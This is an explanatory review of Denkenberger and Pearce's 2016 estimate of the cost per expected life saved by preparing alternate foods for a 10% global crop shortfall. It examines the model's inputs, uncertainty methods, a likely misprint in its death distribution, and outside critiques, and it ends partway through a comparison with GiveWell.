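# Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 estimate of what it costs to save a life with alternate foods

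## What the paper set out to estimate

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated the cost of saving lives by preparing for a global crop failure. This preparation meant learning how to make food quickly from sources other than ordinary crops, such as wood, crop waste and natural gas. They concluded that spending tens of millions of dollars on it before any catastrophe would save lives for between about 0.20 and 400 US dollars each. For comparison, they cited the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of about 3,000 dollars to save a life through the most effective programs against global poverty.

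The lives in the headline figure are expected lives, meaning the lives saved if the catastrophe happens multiplied by the probability that it happens. The catastrophe is a sudden loss of about a tenth of world agricultural output. The dollar figures do not cover a nuclear winter or any other event that darkens the sky for years, although Denkenberger and Pearce are better known for their work on those.

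The article appeared on 21 September 2016 in the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Science*. At the time, Denkenberger worked at Tennessee State University and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Pearce worked in materials science and electrical engineering at Michigan Technological University.

### Food without conventional crops

The idea dates from 2011, when Denkenberger was reading a paper on fungi. Its premise was that mushrooms could have thrived on dead trees after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and its conclusion was that they might rule the world again once humans were extinct. Denkenberger wondered why people should not eat the mushrooms and avoid going extinct, as he recalled in Wiblin and Harris's *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter* (2018), an interview for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. He took the question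 to Pearce, whom he knew from an undergraduate engineering class at Penn State. Pearce said in the Future of Life Institute's *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (2019) that they planned to treat it as an engineering problem rather than a social one.

Denkenberger and Pearce's 2014 book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, described ten ways of producing food without conventional agriculture. Their 2015 paper, *Feeding everyone*, estimated how fast each one could grow after a disaster and found that it was technically possible to keep humanity alive with careful planning and global cooperation. Less was known about the cost. Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, judged that alternate foods, unlike food stockpiles, cost little before a catastrophe, but noted that producers would have to scale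 them up afterwards and that people might not accept them. The 2016 paper tried to estimate what preparation would cost and how many lives it would save.

"Alternate food" here includes animal feed, and if a tenth of the harvest is lost, the feed matters more. One process, already in commercial use, grows bacteria on natural gas from fields too remote for the gas to be sold, and turns the bacteria into feed. Cattle, sheep and goats can digest cellulose, the tough fiber in plants, so farmers could give them crop residues, fallen leaves, manure from other animals and the softened wood left over from growing mushrooms. Pigs and poultry cannot live on fiber, but they can eat food that people throw away, including food too spoiled for people to eat.

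Other sources would feed people directly. Mushrooms grow on wood and logging waste. Green leaves, including pine needles, can be made into a nutritious tea. Leaves can also be made into a protein concentrate by grinding them, pressing out the liquid and boiling it until the protein rises to the surface. Enzymes can break crop residues into edible sugar, which is already a step in making cellulosic ethanol. Spreading nitrogen or other nutrients over part of the ocean would grow algae, which would support more fish.

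The paper emphasizes feed because replacing all the grain in animal diets would more than cover a loss of 10 percent, and people could go on eating meat. Grain supplies about half of the world's calories, and livestock eat 35 percent of the grain, or roughly 18 percent of all calories.

### A tenth of the harvest, or nearly all of it

Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that he used "10% shortfall" as an order-of-magnitude label for losses of roughly 3% to 30%. Such a loss could result from a large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war, a new crop disease, or droughts and floods that strike several major farming regions in the same year.

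The world wastes more than a tenth of its food and feeds more than a tenth to animals, so there would physically be enough for people to eat in such a year. People could still starve because of high prices. Denkenberger and Pearce expected grain to cost about three times as much, based on a British and American task force's report on extreme weather. Wealthier consumers would mostly keep buying meat, and the poor, especially in cities, might be unable to afford grain.

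Readers pressed Denkenberger on this when he announced the paper in a forum post, *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?*. One argued that high prices are easier to deal with than missing food, since philanthropists can pay the difference for the poorest, and that high prices also push farmers to grow more. Denkenberger agreed that subsidies would be the best outcome, but he doubted that they would be large enough. The 2008 price rise had followed a shortfall of only about 1 percent, and the World Food Program was already struggling with existing crises. Alternate foods would lower the price by adding to supply, but he left the size of that effect to future work. This is a real gap, because in a 10% shortfall alternate foods help only by lowering the price of food. The 2016 model includes a probability that alternate foods work, but no food market.

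In a sun-blocking catastrophe, smoke from burning cities after a full-scale nuclear war, or dust and ash from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, could dim sunlight for years and destroy most agriculture. The world's food stores would last only months. Redistributing the remaining harvest could not feed everyone, so alternate foods would have to supply most of what people ate.

Denkenberger and Pearce left the sun-blocking case out of the 2016 calculation and called the omission conservative, because much of the preparation for 10% shortfalls would also help if the sun were blocked. Denkenberger's *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* (2017) repeats that the range of $0.20 to $400 is for 10% shortfalls only. Denkenberger and Pearce covered the sun-blocking case for one country in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (2017), where the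 upper bound was $20,000 per American life. The two calculations are easy to confuse, especially because ALLFED, the non-profit that Denkenberger co-founded to work on these foods, has the abstract of the American paper on its web page for the 2016 one.

### Four ways to prepare

The paper prices four interventions, each of which presupposes the ones before it.

- **Planning** means an international plan for expanding alternate foods after a catastrophe, and briefings for the people who would have to carry it out.
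- **Research** means laboratory experiments and modeling. Someone has to find out which mushrooms grow on which trees, whether crops can stand the cold and strong ultraviolet light of a darkened tropics, and whether people stay healthy on the resulting diet.
- **Development** takes the most promising foods out of the laboratory and shows whether producers can make them at scale.
- **Training** prepares people to act. It ranges from public announcements and instruction for local governments to courses for farmers and for the engineers who would convert factories.

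The headline cost range covers planning, research and development. Training on the scale Denkenberger and Pearce assumed would involve a large number of people worldwide every year, and its estimated cost per life saved was far higher.

In all four cases, the cost covers only preparation. It excludes what governments and companies would later spend on converting factories, collecting leaves or feeding bacteria. The calculation also omits some benefits, such as cheaper food for people who would have survived anyway.

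### The calculation

Four quantities multiplied together give the expected lives saved:

L = p × D × Δs × H

Here p is the probability of a 10% shortfall in any one year, and D is the number of people who would die in it without alternate foods. The chance of success, s, is the probability that alternate foods would feed everyone who would otherwise starve, and Δs is the amount by which an intervention raises it. H is the horizon of effectiveness, the number of years for which the plan or the research stays useful. If the intervention costs C dollars, the cost per expected life is

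C / L = C / (p × D × Δs × H)

As an invented example, suppose a food shortfall has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. A plan costing 20 million dollars raises the chance of preventing those deaths from 1 to 6 percent and stays useful for ten years. The plan would save an expected 0.02 × 100 million × 0.05, or 100,000, lives a year. Over ten years that is a million lives, at 20 dollars each.

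The million lives saved in this example is an average. Over the ten years there is roughly a one-in-five chance of a shortfall, and if one comes, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the plan makes the difference. The 20 million dollars therefore buy about a 1 percent chance of saving 100 million people and a 99 percent chance of saving nobody. Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor changes the answer in proportion. If the true rise in the chance of success were half a percentage point instead of five, each life would cost 200 dollars to save instead of 20.

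In the formula, alternate foods save either everyone or no one, but real famines have outcomes in between. Denkenberger and Pearce suggest treating this as a simplification, so that a 10 percent chance of saving everyone can represent, for example, a 20 percent chance of saving half.

Denkenberger and Pearce multiply the expected lives saved in the first year by the number of years in the horizon. They do not discount later lives, on the grounds that analysts do not usually discount lives and that a growing population would put more people at risk. A commenter on *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?* asked what discounting would do, and Denkenberger answered that it would make no dramatic difference because the concern was with the next couple of decades. This holds for short horizons. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces ten years of benefits to the equivalent of about eight and a half,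 which raises the cost per life by less than a fifth. Over thirty years the increase is about half, which is still small compared with the other uncertainties.

Denkenberger and Pearce also report a benefit-to-cost ratio, a net present value, a payback time and a rate of return, all of which require a dollar value for a human life. The cost per life is the easiest of the five measures to check because it does not depend on that value.

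### Ranges in place of single numbers

Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so Denkenberger and Pearce gave almost every one a 95% credible interval, a range that they believed had a 95% chance of containing the true value. The more familiar confidence interval comes from data on how often something happens, but most of the events in question have never happened. Denkenberger and Pearce based several of the ranges, particularly those for the chance of success, on their own judgment.

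Some values within a range are more likely than others, so each input also needs a probability distribution. For most inputs, Denkenberger and Pearce chose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, is the square root of the product of the range's two bounds. The true value is also as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it, which suits quantities known only to an order of magnitude.

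The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because the high values lie further from the median than the low ones do. For example, the paper puts the chance of accidental full-scale nuclear war between 0.01 and 1 percent a year, with a median of 0.1 percent and a mean of 0.2 percent. The mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's logarithm. When the upper bound is ten times the lower one, as for many inputs in the paper, the mean exceeds the median by about 19 percent. At a ratio of a hundred, the mean is double the median, and at a thousand it is nearly five times as large. The paper models deaths with a gamma distribution, which is also skewed, with a median of 400 million and a mean of 500 million.

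In his announcement, Denkenberger proposed giving the public the median, 10 dollars per expected life, and worried that the media would fixate on the lower bound of 30 cents. The median summarizes the range fairly, but it is not the total cost divided by the average number of lives saved.

Denkenberger and Pearce combined the ranges using a form of Monte Carlo analysis in a program called Analytica. Plain Monte Carlo draws a random value for every input, computes the result, and repeats this many times. The paper's variant, median Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the draws more evenly. Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation* explains that the program cuts each input's distribution into equally probable slices, takes the middle value of each slice, and shuffles these values before combining them with those of the other inputs. Denkenberger and Pearce used 32,000 samples, the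 most that Analytica's *Uncertainty Setup dialog* allows in the program's free and professional editions. The 95% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 800 and highest 800 results.

The sampling avoids combining the extreme values of every input. If five independent lognormal inputs each had a tenfold range, setting them all to their worst values and then all to their best would give answers 100,000 times apart. Inputs very rarely all land at the same extreme, and 95 percent of the sampled results would fall within a range of about 170-fold.

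That narrowing depends on the inputs being independent, which Denkenberger and Pearce assumed except where they noted otherwise. They acknowledged that a plan's cost, chance of success and time horizon are connected. A more expensive plan would fund continued briefing and updating, and so should last longer. Drawing the three separately sometimes combines a high cost with a low chance of success and a short horizon, which makes the upper end of the cost range too high. They consider this conservative, but it doesn't correct for an input range that is wrong, and they write that the result is only as reliable as the intervals that go into it.

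## How likely the catastrophe is and how many would die

Denkenberger and Pearce put the chance of a 10% shortfall at between 0.3 and 3 percent in any one year. The median of that range is just under 1 percent and the mean about 1.1 percent. They gave figures for four causes:

| Cause | Chance per year | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815 | 0.1% | 8% |
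| Accidental full-scale nuclear war | 0.2% | 15% |
| Abrupt regional climate change | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extreme weather in several farming regions at once | 1% | 76% |

The probabilities of the eruption, the war and the climate change add up to 0.31 percent, roughly the lower end of the range. The lower end therefore excludes extreme weather. For the upper end, Denkenberger and Pearce noted that the risk from weather was rising and that they had no figures for several other causes, including a regional nuclear war, a medium-sized asteroid, a new crop disease and the loss of all the world's bees.

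The eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, caused the "year without a summer" and the famines of 1816. Later work suggests that 0.1 percent is a reasonable estimate of the annual chance of such an eruption, and perhaps a low one. A commenter on CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a 2023 study by a group that compares causes for donors, pointed out that the usual index of eruption size measures ash, while cooling depends on sulfur. An eruption in Tambora's class can therefore cool the climate as much as a far larger one. In its 2024 report, CEARCH estimated a 1-in-400 (0.25 percent) chance each year, mainly from volcanoes, of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C on average. However, one degree of cooling would not necessarily destroy a tenth of the harvest.

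Abrupt regional climate change here means cooling of about 10°C within a decade, which has happened naturally several times. Denkenberger and Pearce earlier estimated that greenhouse gas emissions could make it ten times as likely. Even so, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total.

### Extreme weather

About three-quarters of the summed probability comes from the figure for extreme weather, which Denkenberger and Pearce took from the 2015 summary report by Bailey and colleagues for the British and American task force. The Global Food Security programme, the British body that convened the task force, calls the analysis preliminary and puts the risk of failures in several major farming regions at 1 in 100 years, rising to 1 in 30 by 2040.

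The technical annex to that report, *Climate and global crop production shocks* by Challinor, Elliott and colleagues, is more cautious. It says the risk of simultaneous failures "has not yet been quantified." Its own 1-in-100 figure describes a production loss expected once a century under twentieth-century conditions. Crop models suggested that within a few decades, a loss that large might come every 30 years. This shows how quickly the risk could grow, but it does not establish that a 10 percent loss has a 1 percent chance of happening now.

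Challinor and colleagues also built a scenario for each of the four main crops based on a bad year in the recent record. World production falls by 12 percent for maize (as in 1988), 8.5 percent for soybeans (1988–89), 6 percent for wheat (2003) and 4 percent for rice (2002–03). If all four losses happened in the same year, the combined harvest would fall by about 7 percent by weight, which is within the 3 to 30 percent range that Denkenberger counts as a 10% shortfall. A 1 percent chance of this happening in any given year is a plausible guess, but fifty years of harvest records are not enough to test it.

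### Nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled one way a war between the United States and Russia could start, in which leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. They started with the false alarms that American warning systems produced between 1977 and 1983. They then estimated how often an alarm would reach the country's leaders, how likely the leaders would be to launch, and how often a crisis would make them more likely to believe the warning.

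In their main case, the yearly chance of war had a median of 0.9 percent and a mean of 2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 0.02 to 7 percent. In a second case, which assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent.

Denkenberger and Pearce cite Barrett and colleagues for their range of 0.01 to 1 percent a year. The mean of that range, 0.2 percent, is a tenth of the mean in Barrett and colleagues' main case, and Denkenberger and Pearce do not explain the difference. Using 2 percent instead would raise the combined probability of the four causes from 1.3 to 3.1 percent a year, slightly above the top of their range for the combined probability.

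Denkenberger's later forum posts on the cost-effectiveness of alternate foods used an interval of 0.02 to 7 percent for the yearly chance of nuclear war. In one of them he also raised his mean estimate for 10 percent food shortfalls to 3 percent a year, because he thought they should be considerably more likely than full-scale nuclear war. A reader objected that a 7 percent chance would mean a nuclear war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with 75 years without one.

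Denkenberger agreed that 72 years without nuclear war would cut off the high end of the distribution. He defended the order of magnitude with a calculation by Anders Sandberg, who had made a parallel model. Sandberg first treated every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Updating on 72 years without a nuclear war gave about 1.4 percent, which he then halved. Denkenberger also cited Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who estimates the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent.

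If the yearly chance were 7 percent, the probability of 72 years without a war would be about half a percent. At 2 percent it would be 23 percent, and at 0.2 percent it would be 87 percent. The historical record therefore practically rules out 7 percent, but it doesn't show whether 2 percent or 0.2 percent is closer to the truth. Sandberg's 1.4 percent also depends heavily on his starting assumption that a yearly chance of 50 percent was as likely as one of 1 percent.

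The 2024 CEARCH report used a lower figure, about 0.1 percent a year for a war involving the United States, Russia or China with at least 100 nuclear detonations. ALLFED objected in a forum reply that CEARCH had left out peer-reviewed estimates of up to about 1 percent.

In their 2016 calculation, Denkenberger and Pearce treat nuclear war only as an event that would destroy at least a tenth of the harvest. They thought the loss would probably be much larger, but the paper does not give a separate probability of nuclear winter. In their 2017 paper on the United States, they do estimate the steps separately. They give full-scale nuclear war a 0.3 percent yearly chance, and give such a war a 20 percent chance of causing mass starvation in the United States because smoke would block the sun. The yearly chance of that starvation is therefore 0.06 percent.

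Denkenberger later explained that he put the chance of a near-complete loss of crops as low as 20 percent because he had allowed for attacks on industry and on the other side's weapons. He would have put it at about 50 percent if the attackers aimed to kill as many people as possible.

### The dispute over soot

How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends on what burns and how high the smoke rises. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and spread around the world.

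Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and Alan Robock of Rutgers University are among the researchers who expect severe cooling. A recent study of maize harvests, reported by the news site Firstpost, used scenarios in which a war between India and Pakistan puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and a full-scale war between the United States and Russia puts in 150 million tonnes or more. According to 2022 calculations based on this line of research, more than 2 billion people could die after the smaller war and more than 5 billion after the larger one if food trade stopped and people adapted only to a limited extent.

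In 2018, by contrast, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a limited war and found significant global cooling highly unlikely. Their model turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot, the worst case for a given amount of fuel. Robock's group replied that outsiders could not replicate the work because the data and code were not easily available, and ALLFED argued that the fire model could not reproduce real firestorms.

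The disagreement over soot affects the estimated cooling more than the number of weapons does. When CEARCH limited its model to wars with over 1,000 detonations, rather than 100 or more, the cooling at the 75th percentile rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. When it instead assumed 10 to 100 percent of the soot predicted in Toon's work, the figure rose to 3°C.

The year before, CEARCH had given a large nuclear war a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear winter, by combining estimates of 60 percent, 9 percent and 0.04 percent. A commenter showed that taking the geometric mean of the odds would give less than 4 percent. The report's author answered that it would be unjustifiably confident to put the chance that low when some experts considered nuclear winter almost inevitable.

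The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modeling and did not predict the outcome of any war. It found large uncertainties at every step, including how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble, how much soot they would produce and how much of it rain would remove. It also noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. It proposed four scenarios for future work, ranging from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads.

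The National Academies recommended that researchers run the same scenarios through several models and compare the results. As of early 2026, nobody had done this for nuclear winter, and published estimates of its likelihood still ranged from impossible to guaranteed.

The soot dispute has little effect on the probability of a shortfall in the 2016 calculation. Even if nuclear war never reduced the harvest, the summed probability of the four causes would only fall from 1.3 to 1.1 percent a year. The dispute has a larger effect on the estimated number of deaths, because the upper end of that estimate comes from work on famine after a regional nuclear war.

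### From 20 million deaths to 2 billion

Denkenberger and Pearce estimated that a 10% shortfall without alternate foods would kill between about 20 million and 2 billion people. This death toll influenced the spread in the cost per life saved far more than any other input.

At the lower end, governments and charities help most of the poor to buy food, and rationing or high prices lead rich countries to waste less and feed less grain to animals. If the crisis lasts only a year or two, loans might be enough. Denkenberger and Pearce still doubted that deaths could be close to zero, because malnutrition would make people more vulnerable to disease, a pandemic would be more likely, and aid might not reach everyone who needed it. They noted that hunger-related disease was already killing 6.5 million people a year.

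In the upper-end scenario, 2 billion people die. Countries stop exporting food, as India, Vietnam, Egypt and China did in 2008, when the shortage was far smaller. Households hoard, and fighting over food makes the famine worse. The 2 billion figure comes from a 2013 report by Ira Helfand, who was counting the people *at risk* of starvation after a regional nuclear war. Treating all of them as deaths makes it a very pessimistic upper bound.

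The median of 400 million deaths has a simpler basis. About 870 million people were chronically malnourished, and Denkenberger and Pearce thought these people could starve quickly if food prices rose sharply or local harvests failed. They reasoned that once 400 million people, about 6 percent of the world's population, had died, the food they no longer ate would help feed the others. This gives only a rough idea of scale, because Denkenberger and Pearce did not calculate how many people would be priced out of the market or for how long. Malnourished people also eat less than average, so their deaths would free less than 6 percent of the food supply.

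Denkenberger and Pearce used the same range of deaths for every cause of a food shortfall. They expected a shortfall to last about one year after extreme weather and more than ten after a nuclear war, and they widened the range to allow for this. But extreme weather accounts for most of the probability, so the median should mostly reflect a single year of bad harvests, and 400 million deaths is a very high median for such a year.

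There is also an apparent error in the paper's description of the distribution. A footnote gives it as a gamma distribution with a shape of 1.1, a scale of 1 billion and a maximum of 7 billion. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape multiplied by its scale, so this one would have a mean of about 1.1 billion deaths, twice the figure in the text. Halving the scale gives results that match the text much better:

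| | Scale of 1 billion | Scale of 0.5 billion | Stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5th percentile | 37 million | 19 million | about 20 million |
| Median | 790 million | 395 million | 400 million |
| Mean | 1.1 billion | 550 million | about 500 million |
| 97.5th percentile | 3.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |

The footnote is therefore probably a misprint. If the model did use a scale of 1 billion, it would give about twice the expected deaths and about half the cost per life that the stated inputs imply.

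A lognormal distribution with the same two bounds would have a median of 200 million and a mean of 400 million. Denkenberger and Pearce wrote that the lognormal did not behave reasonably for this input, and that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of distribution.

### Comparison with past famines

A 1.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 550 million people on average comes to about 6 million expected deaths a year. The paper's rounded figures of 1% and 500 million give 5 million. Averaged over time, 10% food shortfalls would therefore kill nearly as many people as hunger-related disease, which Denkenberger and Pearce put at 6.5 million deaths a year.

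Past famines killed far fewer people. Estimates for the twentieth century are usually somewhat more than 70 million deaths, or less than 1 million a year. Adjusting for today's larger population roughly doubles that. War and government policy caused many of those deaths, and none of the famines followed a sudden loss of a tenth of the world's food.

Tambora, which erupted in 1815, is a closer comparison. The world then had about 1 billion people, so a death toll of 6 percent would have been about 60 million. The eruption, and the hunger and disease that followed, killed tens of thousands of people on nearby islands, and parts of Europe and Asia had famines. The known deaths are far below 60 million, though records for much of Asia are poor.

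One such event in two centuries is consistent with a yearly chance of around 1 percent. At that rate, more than a third of centuries would pass without a 10% shortfall, so the low number of famine deaths in the twentieth century is weak evidence about the risk. The paper's estimate does not match Tambora in the number of people who died.

Tambora may still be a poor guide to a modern shortfall. More people now live in cities and have to buy their food, and production is concentrated in fewer places. Challinor and colleagues found that the United States and China grow almost 60 percent of the world's maize, and that such concentration had generally increased over recent decades. Denkenberger and Pearce also point to the Bengal famine of 1943, which was much worse than the loss of food alone would explain.

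Other changes should reduce the death toll. The world is much richer than it was in 1816, aid can travel further, and people could eat the large amount of grain that farmers now feed to animals. The historical comparison cannot rule out hundreds of millions of deaths, but it offers little support for treating 400 million as the middle of the range.

### Cheaper ways to fill the gap

If the world has enough food for everyone after a 10% shortfall, people may not need alternate foods. In 2017 a forum reader asked Denkenberger why alternate foods would be cheaper than farming more land or growing crops that provide more calories per dollar. He answered that a 10% shortfall was "more about alternate feed than alternate food." He pointed to natural gas, food waste and crop residues as sources, and thought residues alone could replace more than a tenth of the food people ate.

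His answer shows that enough material exists, but it does not compare costs. Denkenberger and Pearce also acknowledge in their 2016 paper that nobody had worked out what each alternate food would cost in a 10% shortfall.

A 2023 report by CEARCH raised the same objection. It assumed that alternate foods would make no significant difference after a crop disease, extreme weather or an eruption like Tambora's. It said that redirecting animal feed, rationing and moving crops to other areas would in theory be enough to feed everyone, although it conceded that alternate foods might supply protein or extra feed. A commenter asked whether this allowed for high prices, and cited a 2015 study in which such an eruption left 1 to 3 billion people without food each year, though the commenter thought that figure was probably too high. The author replied that "in theory" meant with good global coordination,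 probably including a lot of food aid or large loans. The author also thought it would be cheaper to slaughter livestock and give their feed to people than to scale up expensive new foods.

In its 2024 reply to CEARCH, ALLFED said that a 1 percent loss of output raises food prices by about 7 percent, so the ability to produce another 19 percent of the world's calories at short notice could save millions of lives. If that rule held for a 10 percent loss, prices would rise by about 70 percent, or nearly 100 percent if the increases compound. Both figures are well below the tripling that Denkenberger and Pearce assumed, although prices might rise faster as a shortage deepens.

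ALLFED also counts relocating crops and farming more land as resilient foods, and expects both to be a large part of the response to smaller shortfalls. This brings its position closer to CEARCH's, but it does not support the 2016 estimate, which leaves those measures out.

Much of the disagreement is about what governments would do. Alternate feed could free grain for the poor if governments left food distribution to the market, but it would add little if they rationed meat or paid for the poor to eat.

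The 2016 estimate gives more weight to the second case. Its distribution, with the scale corrected, gives only about a 15 percent chance that fewer than 100 million people would die without alternate foods. If cheaper measures kept the average death toll to 50 million, a tenth of the paper's figure, saving each life through alternate foods would cost about ten times as much.

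## What preparation buys and what a life costs

Denkenberger and Pearce used the following values for each step of preparation, all of them 95% credible intervals except the fixed ten years for training:

| Preparation in place | Chance of success | Cost of the added step | Horizon of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what existed in 2016 | 0.1–1% | – | – |
| A plan | 1–10% | $1–30 million | 3–30 years |
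| Plan and research | 3–30% | $10–100 million | 6–60 years |
| Plan, research and development | 7–70% | $10–100 million | 6–60 years |
| All of these and training | 9–90% | $10–100 billion | 10 years |

### Where the costs come from

The research budget has the clearest basis. A year of a graduate student's work in the United States costs about 100,000 dollars, including equipment and overheads. A targeted experiment, such as growing one organism on one kind of feedstock, takes about three years to produce a paper, so each study costs about 300,000 dollars. The budget range would fund roughly 30 to 300 studies.

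That budget is not enough to test everything. About 100 tree species make up half of the world's standing timber, and testing hundreds of feedstocks with many different foods could cost billions of dollars. The budget assumes that researchers choose their experiments carefully and extrapolate to untested species. Denkenberger and Pearce thought that testing even one hardwood and one softwood would be informative, because the two differ so much chemically. Crop residues should need fewer tests, since rice, maize and wheat dominate world farming.

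Denkenberger and Pearce calculate that training 3 percent of the world's population for five hours a year, at 10 dollars an hour including the value of their time, would cost roughly 10 billion dollars a year. Training a tenth as many people would cost about 1 billion. Over ten years, these amounts come to the 100 billion and 10 billion dollars for training in the table.

The reasoning behind the other costs is looser. One million dollars would pay for a few person-years of planning and some briefings, while $30 million would allow for continuous updating and cost overruns. Development gets the same budget as research because, although larger trials cost more, only the most promising foods would reach that stage.

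The time horizons have very little justification. The shorter horizon for a plan, three years, is similar to a presidential term, and the longer one assumes more maintenance. Denkenberger and Pearce reasoned that research generally lasts longer than planning, so they doubled both ends of the range for research.

### The chances of success

Denkenberger and Pearce began their estimate of the chances of success with the preparation that already existed. They noted that at least 700,000 people had heard of alternate foods through about ten articles, podcasts and talks. If there were some warning of a catastrophe, these people could use the media attention to inform everyone else. Others might also invent the same solutions independently. These are reasons to think the chance of success is above zero without further preparation, but they do not show whether it is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The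 higher that chance is, the less a plan could add to it.

The later ranges follow what Denkenberger and Pearce call "a logical progression." Their means rise from 0.4 percent with existing preparation to 3.8 percent with a plan, 11 percent with research, 26 percent with development and 50 percent with training. Research and development add far more than the plan does.

Denkenberger and Pearce justify the gain they expect from research by arguing that the main uncertainty about alternate foods is whether they would work as proposed. This argument is more convincing for a sun-blocking catastrophe than for a 10% shortfall. Some of the feeds for a shortfall are already in use, and much would depend on prices, how fast producers could expand, and what governments did. Laboratory work affects these factors only indirectly. Outside reviewers later judged the estimated chances of success too high.

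### The one-point minimum

Because the ranges overlap, a random draw can give a plan a lower chance of success than no plan. Denkenberger and Pearce considered it unreasonable for a plan to add less than one percentage point, so they set that as the minimum for planning and also for research, development and training. If the draws are independent, the minimum takes effect in about 8 percent of them for planning, 14 percent for research, 17 percent for development and 20 percent for training.

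The model's minimum gain of one percentage point excludes plans that achieve nothing, for example because governments ignore them when the crisis comes. It also excludes plans that make things worse, but it is reasonable to assume that these would be unusual. The chance of success without a plan has a median of about 0.3 percent, so even the least useful plan in the model typically makes success about four times as likely.

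Allowing for failure would have little effect on the average cost per life. If a plan had a one-in-five chance of achieving nothing, it would save a fifth fewer lives on average, and the cost per life would rise by a quarter. The upper end of the range would change much more, because a plan that saves nobody has an infinite cost per life. If the chance of this were more than 2.5 percent, the upper end of the 95% interval would be infinite. The upper bound of 400 dollars therefore depends on the assumption that preparation always helps.

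Preparation could also do some harm. Denkenberger's 2018 forum post *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* allows for moral hazard, here the possibility that countries would keep larger nuclear arsenals if they knew a backup food supply existed. He estimated that this would reduce the benefit of preparation by an average of 4 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 2 percent for 10 percent food shortfalls, many of which have nothing to do with weapons. A 2 percent loss barely changes the cost per life saved.

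### Working out the cost per life

For planning, the mean chance of a shortfall is 1.13 percent a year and the mean death toll is 500 million. A plan raises the chance of success by an average of 3.4 percentage points and stays useful for an average of 11.3 years. Multiplying these gives the expected lives saved:

0.0113 × 500 million × 0.034 × 11.3 ≈ 2.2 million

The median cost of a plan is about $5.5 million, or $2.50 per expected life saved. Using the mean cost of $8 million would raise this to about $3.70.

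The same method gives the following results for the other steps, shown beside the intervals that Denkenberger and Pearce published:

| Step | Average gain in chance of success | Expected lives saved | Median cost | Cost per life from these figures | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3.4 points | 2.2 million | $5.5 million | $2.50 | $0.30–300 |
| Research | 7.5 points | 9.5 million | $32 million | $3.30 | $0.30–400 |
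| Development | 15 points | 19 million | $32 million | $1.70 | $0.20–400 |
| Training | 24 points | 13 million | $32 billion | $2,400 | $200–700,000 |

Research and development cost about six times as much as planning, but they add more to the chance of success and last twice as long, so the cost per life saved is similar. Training adds the most to the chance of success, but it costs about a thousand times as much as research and development. The published median for training is 6,000 dollars per life saved.

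The paper's conclusion gives the lower bound for planning, research and development as about 30 cents, although its results for development go as low as 20 cents.

### Why 400 dollars is not the worst case

With every input for planning at the unfavorable end of its range, the chance of a shortfall is 0.3 percent a year and 20 million people would die in one. The plan costs 30 million dollars, lasts three years, and raises the chance of success by one percentage point. It would save 1,800 expected lives, at about 17,000 dollars per life. With every input at the favorable end, saving a life would cost about half a cent.

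The published upper bound for planning is only 300 dollars because it is a percentile, with one in forty of the sampled results above it. The model used 32,000 draws. If the inputs are independent, all five would be as bad as in the 17,000-dollar case only about once in 30 million draws.

Combining the stated inputs independently, with the corrected death distribution, gives a planning cost of about 25 cents to 300 dollars per life saved, close to the published range. This is good evidence that the paper's footnote on deaths is a misprint and that the model used the right numbers.

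The assumption that deaths and the chance of success are independent is questionable. If countries banned food exports, hoarded and fought, many people would die, and an international plan would be less likely to work. The plan would be more likely to work if governments cooperated, but fewer people would then need it. In that case, multiplying the average number of deaths by the average chance of success overstates the number of lives saved.

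Suppose, for illustration, that half of all catastrophes meet a disorderly response, in which 900 million people would die and the plan adds one percentage point. In the other half, 100 million would die and the plan adds 5.8 points. The averages are still 500 million deaths and 3.4 points. But the plan would save an average of 7.4 million people per catastrophe, not the 17 million found by multiplying the averages, so the cost per life would more than double.

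In the planning case, the number of deaths accounts for a little over 40 percent of the spread in the cost per life, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of the plan accounts for just under a quarter, and the gain in the chance of success for about an eighth. This ranking depends on how wide Denkenberger and Pearce made each range. They gave the chances of success only tenfold ranges and a minimum gain, although they had very little evidence for them. Wider ranges would have made the gain in the chance of success account for more of the spread.

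### Comparison with GiveWell

The paper's comparison figure of 3,000 dollars for saving a life dates from 2015. A copy of the page it cites, GiveWell's *Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas*, gives a figure of about 3,400 dollars for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets.

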